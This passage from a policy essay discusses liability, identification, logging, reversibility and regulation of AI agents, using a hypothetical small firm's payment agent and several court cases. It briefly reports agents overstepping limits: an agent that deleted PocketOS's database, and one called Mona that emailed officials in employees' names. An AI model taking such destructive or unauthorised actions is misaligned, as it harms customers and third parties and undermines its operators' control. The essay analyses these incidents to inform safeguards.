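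Suppose the payment agent sends £4,000 to the wrong company. The kettle firm still owes its supplier, because paying someone else doesn't settle the debt. It can ask the recipient to return the money, and an honest company probably will. If the money is gone, the firm can try to recover its loss from the agent's vendor, but software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at the fees the customer has paid. At £50 a month, that would be £600 after a year. IMDA advises companies to agree by contract beforehand who is responsible for what, though a small firm may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

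The hardest cases involve people who have no contract with the developer. The car rental firms that used PocketOS didn't choose Cursor or Anthropic's model, but they lost their bookings for a weekend. They might have a claim against a developer under the SAFE AI Act, depending on how the final text defines a third party and an unintended action. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects more disputes over who should bear such costs.

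In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants claim that Workday's screening software discriminated against them. A federal judge in California allowed them to sue Workday as well as the employers that had used the software. In May 2025, she let an age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of a much larger group. She hasn't found Workday liable, but her rulings mean that a developer may have to defend itself in court when its customers delegate decisions to its software.

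In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, another federal judge in California provisionally barred Perplexity's shopping agent from customers' Amazon accounts in March 2026, finding that the customers' permission probably wasn't enough without Amazon's. An appeals court suspended the order later that month. The case matters to the kettle firm because a payment agent might also need to log in to the firm's suppliers' websites.

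The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove fault. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses renewed calls for such a law after incidents involving agents. A revised EU law on defective products covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and doesn't require victims to prove negligence. But only individuals can claim compensation, and not for data they use professionally, so the law wouldn't have helped a business like PocketOS recover the cost of a deleted database.

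### Identifying agents and reversing their actions

A firm that keeps complete records of its own agent may still not know who is behind another agent that emails it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) argues that agents need shared systems outside any single company, much as websites rely on common protocols for secure connections. It proposes ways to link an agent to the person or company responsible for it, certify facts about it, report incidents and undo its actions.

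An identifier could work like a vehicle's number plate. If the kettle firm's agent disputed an invoice, the supplier could check which firm had authorised the agent, what it was allowed to agree to and whom to call about a mistake. The officials who received Mona's emails in employees' names could have seen from an identifier that an agent had sent them. However, an identifier doesn't prove that an agent is reliable.

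Somebody has to issue the identifiers and decide who can look up the owner. A public register would make it easier to trace harm but might also reveal which companies a person deals with. According to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026), Singapore's parliament debated a national digital identity system in November, and the government said it was working with industry and other countries on standards for agents.

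Compatible logs would help people reconstruct events that involve several companies. Suppose a supplier's agent sends a corrected invoice and the kettle firm's agent pays both versions. Each firm's log shows its own agent behaving sensibly. If both logs use the same transaction number and record message times, an investigator can see that the correction arrived before the first payment and that the paying agent treated it as a new bill. The firms would not need to publish their logs, as long as an investigator could match them.

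Reversing an agent's action requires cooperation from whoever it affected. A bank could hold the agent's payments for 24 hours so that the owner can cancel any mistakes the next morning. But a supplier couldn't treat a payment as final until the hold ended, and a dishonest buyer could collect the goods and then cancel. The parties therefore need to agree in advance on who can reverse a payment, for how long and on what grounds.

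*Quoine v. B2C2*, a 2020 decision by Singapore's Court of Appeal, shows what can happen without such an agreement. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs made trades at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, which the court held was a breach of contract. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software, which always behaved the same way in the same circumstances. That test would be much harder to apply to an agent whose developer can't predict what contracts it will make.

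### What developers disclose

IMDA advises companies to ask vendors what their agents can do and how they handle data. A small firm will usually have to rely on what the vendor publishes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 prominent agents and invited the developers to correct it. The researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no outside testing for 23. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

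A developer may have tested its agent without publishing a report, and the index covers disclosures only up to the end of 2025. But tests of the underlying model can't replace tests of the whole agent, because the agent's scaffold and permissions affect what it does. If the kettle firm's owner can't find out how often a payment agent pays the wrong account, she and every other customer have to test it themselves.

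### Should the rules be binding?

The case for binding rules is strongest where the people at risk have no say over the safeguards. A firm that skips testing keeps all the savings, while its suppliers bear some of the resulting losses. This puts careful companies at a disadvantage unless the law makes their competitors take the same precautions. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors make a similar argument about developers. "No industry gets to police itself", Representative Sara Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

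Voluntary guidance is easier to change than binding rules. IMDA updated its framework within four months, whereas the EU had to postpone its high-risk rules before they took effect. Binding rules can also cost a small firm more than its agent is worth. If the required tests cost £5,000 and the payment agent saves £300 a month, the firm would take 17 months to recover the cost, and a new model might require another round of tests. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks of AI, argues in a statement on Capitol Releases that fixed rules can't keep up and that the government should rely on competing verifiers who are accountable for results. But verifiers who compete for customers may be tempted to pass those customers' systems, so the verifiers would also need oversight.

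The argument about speed applies mainly to technical details, such as which tests an agent should pass. Keeping logs, naming a responsible person and reporting serious losses will make sense whatever model an agent runs on. American regulators already require crash reports and recalls for driverless cars, even though their software changes constantly. The law could make agent vendors do most of the work, since a vendor can build one logging system for thousands of firms like the kettle shop.

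Liability alone is a weak substitute for these duties. A supplier that loses £750 is unlikely to sue, and customers can't sue over mistakes they never learn about. Anyone who does sue will need the agent's logs to prove what happened. It therefore seems reasonable to require logs and incident reports for agents that can cause serious losses, and to leave the choice of tests to guidance until there is better evidence about which tests predict failures. The case studies in Singapore's framework don't yet provide that evidence, because companies volunteered them and they don't compare failure rates with and without the framework's safeguards.

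Singapore's government said in October that its existing guidelines covered agents while it reviewed the safeguards (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). It is also considering stronger protections for high-risk uses (CNA, 2026, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*). The following week it released a kit that helps companies test which tools an agent uses, what data it reads and what it decides (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). The government will also accredit firms that test AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*). If those firms agree on how many payments to test and how many errors to allow, banks and insurers could require an agent to pass before it handles money, even if the framework stays voluntary.
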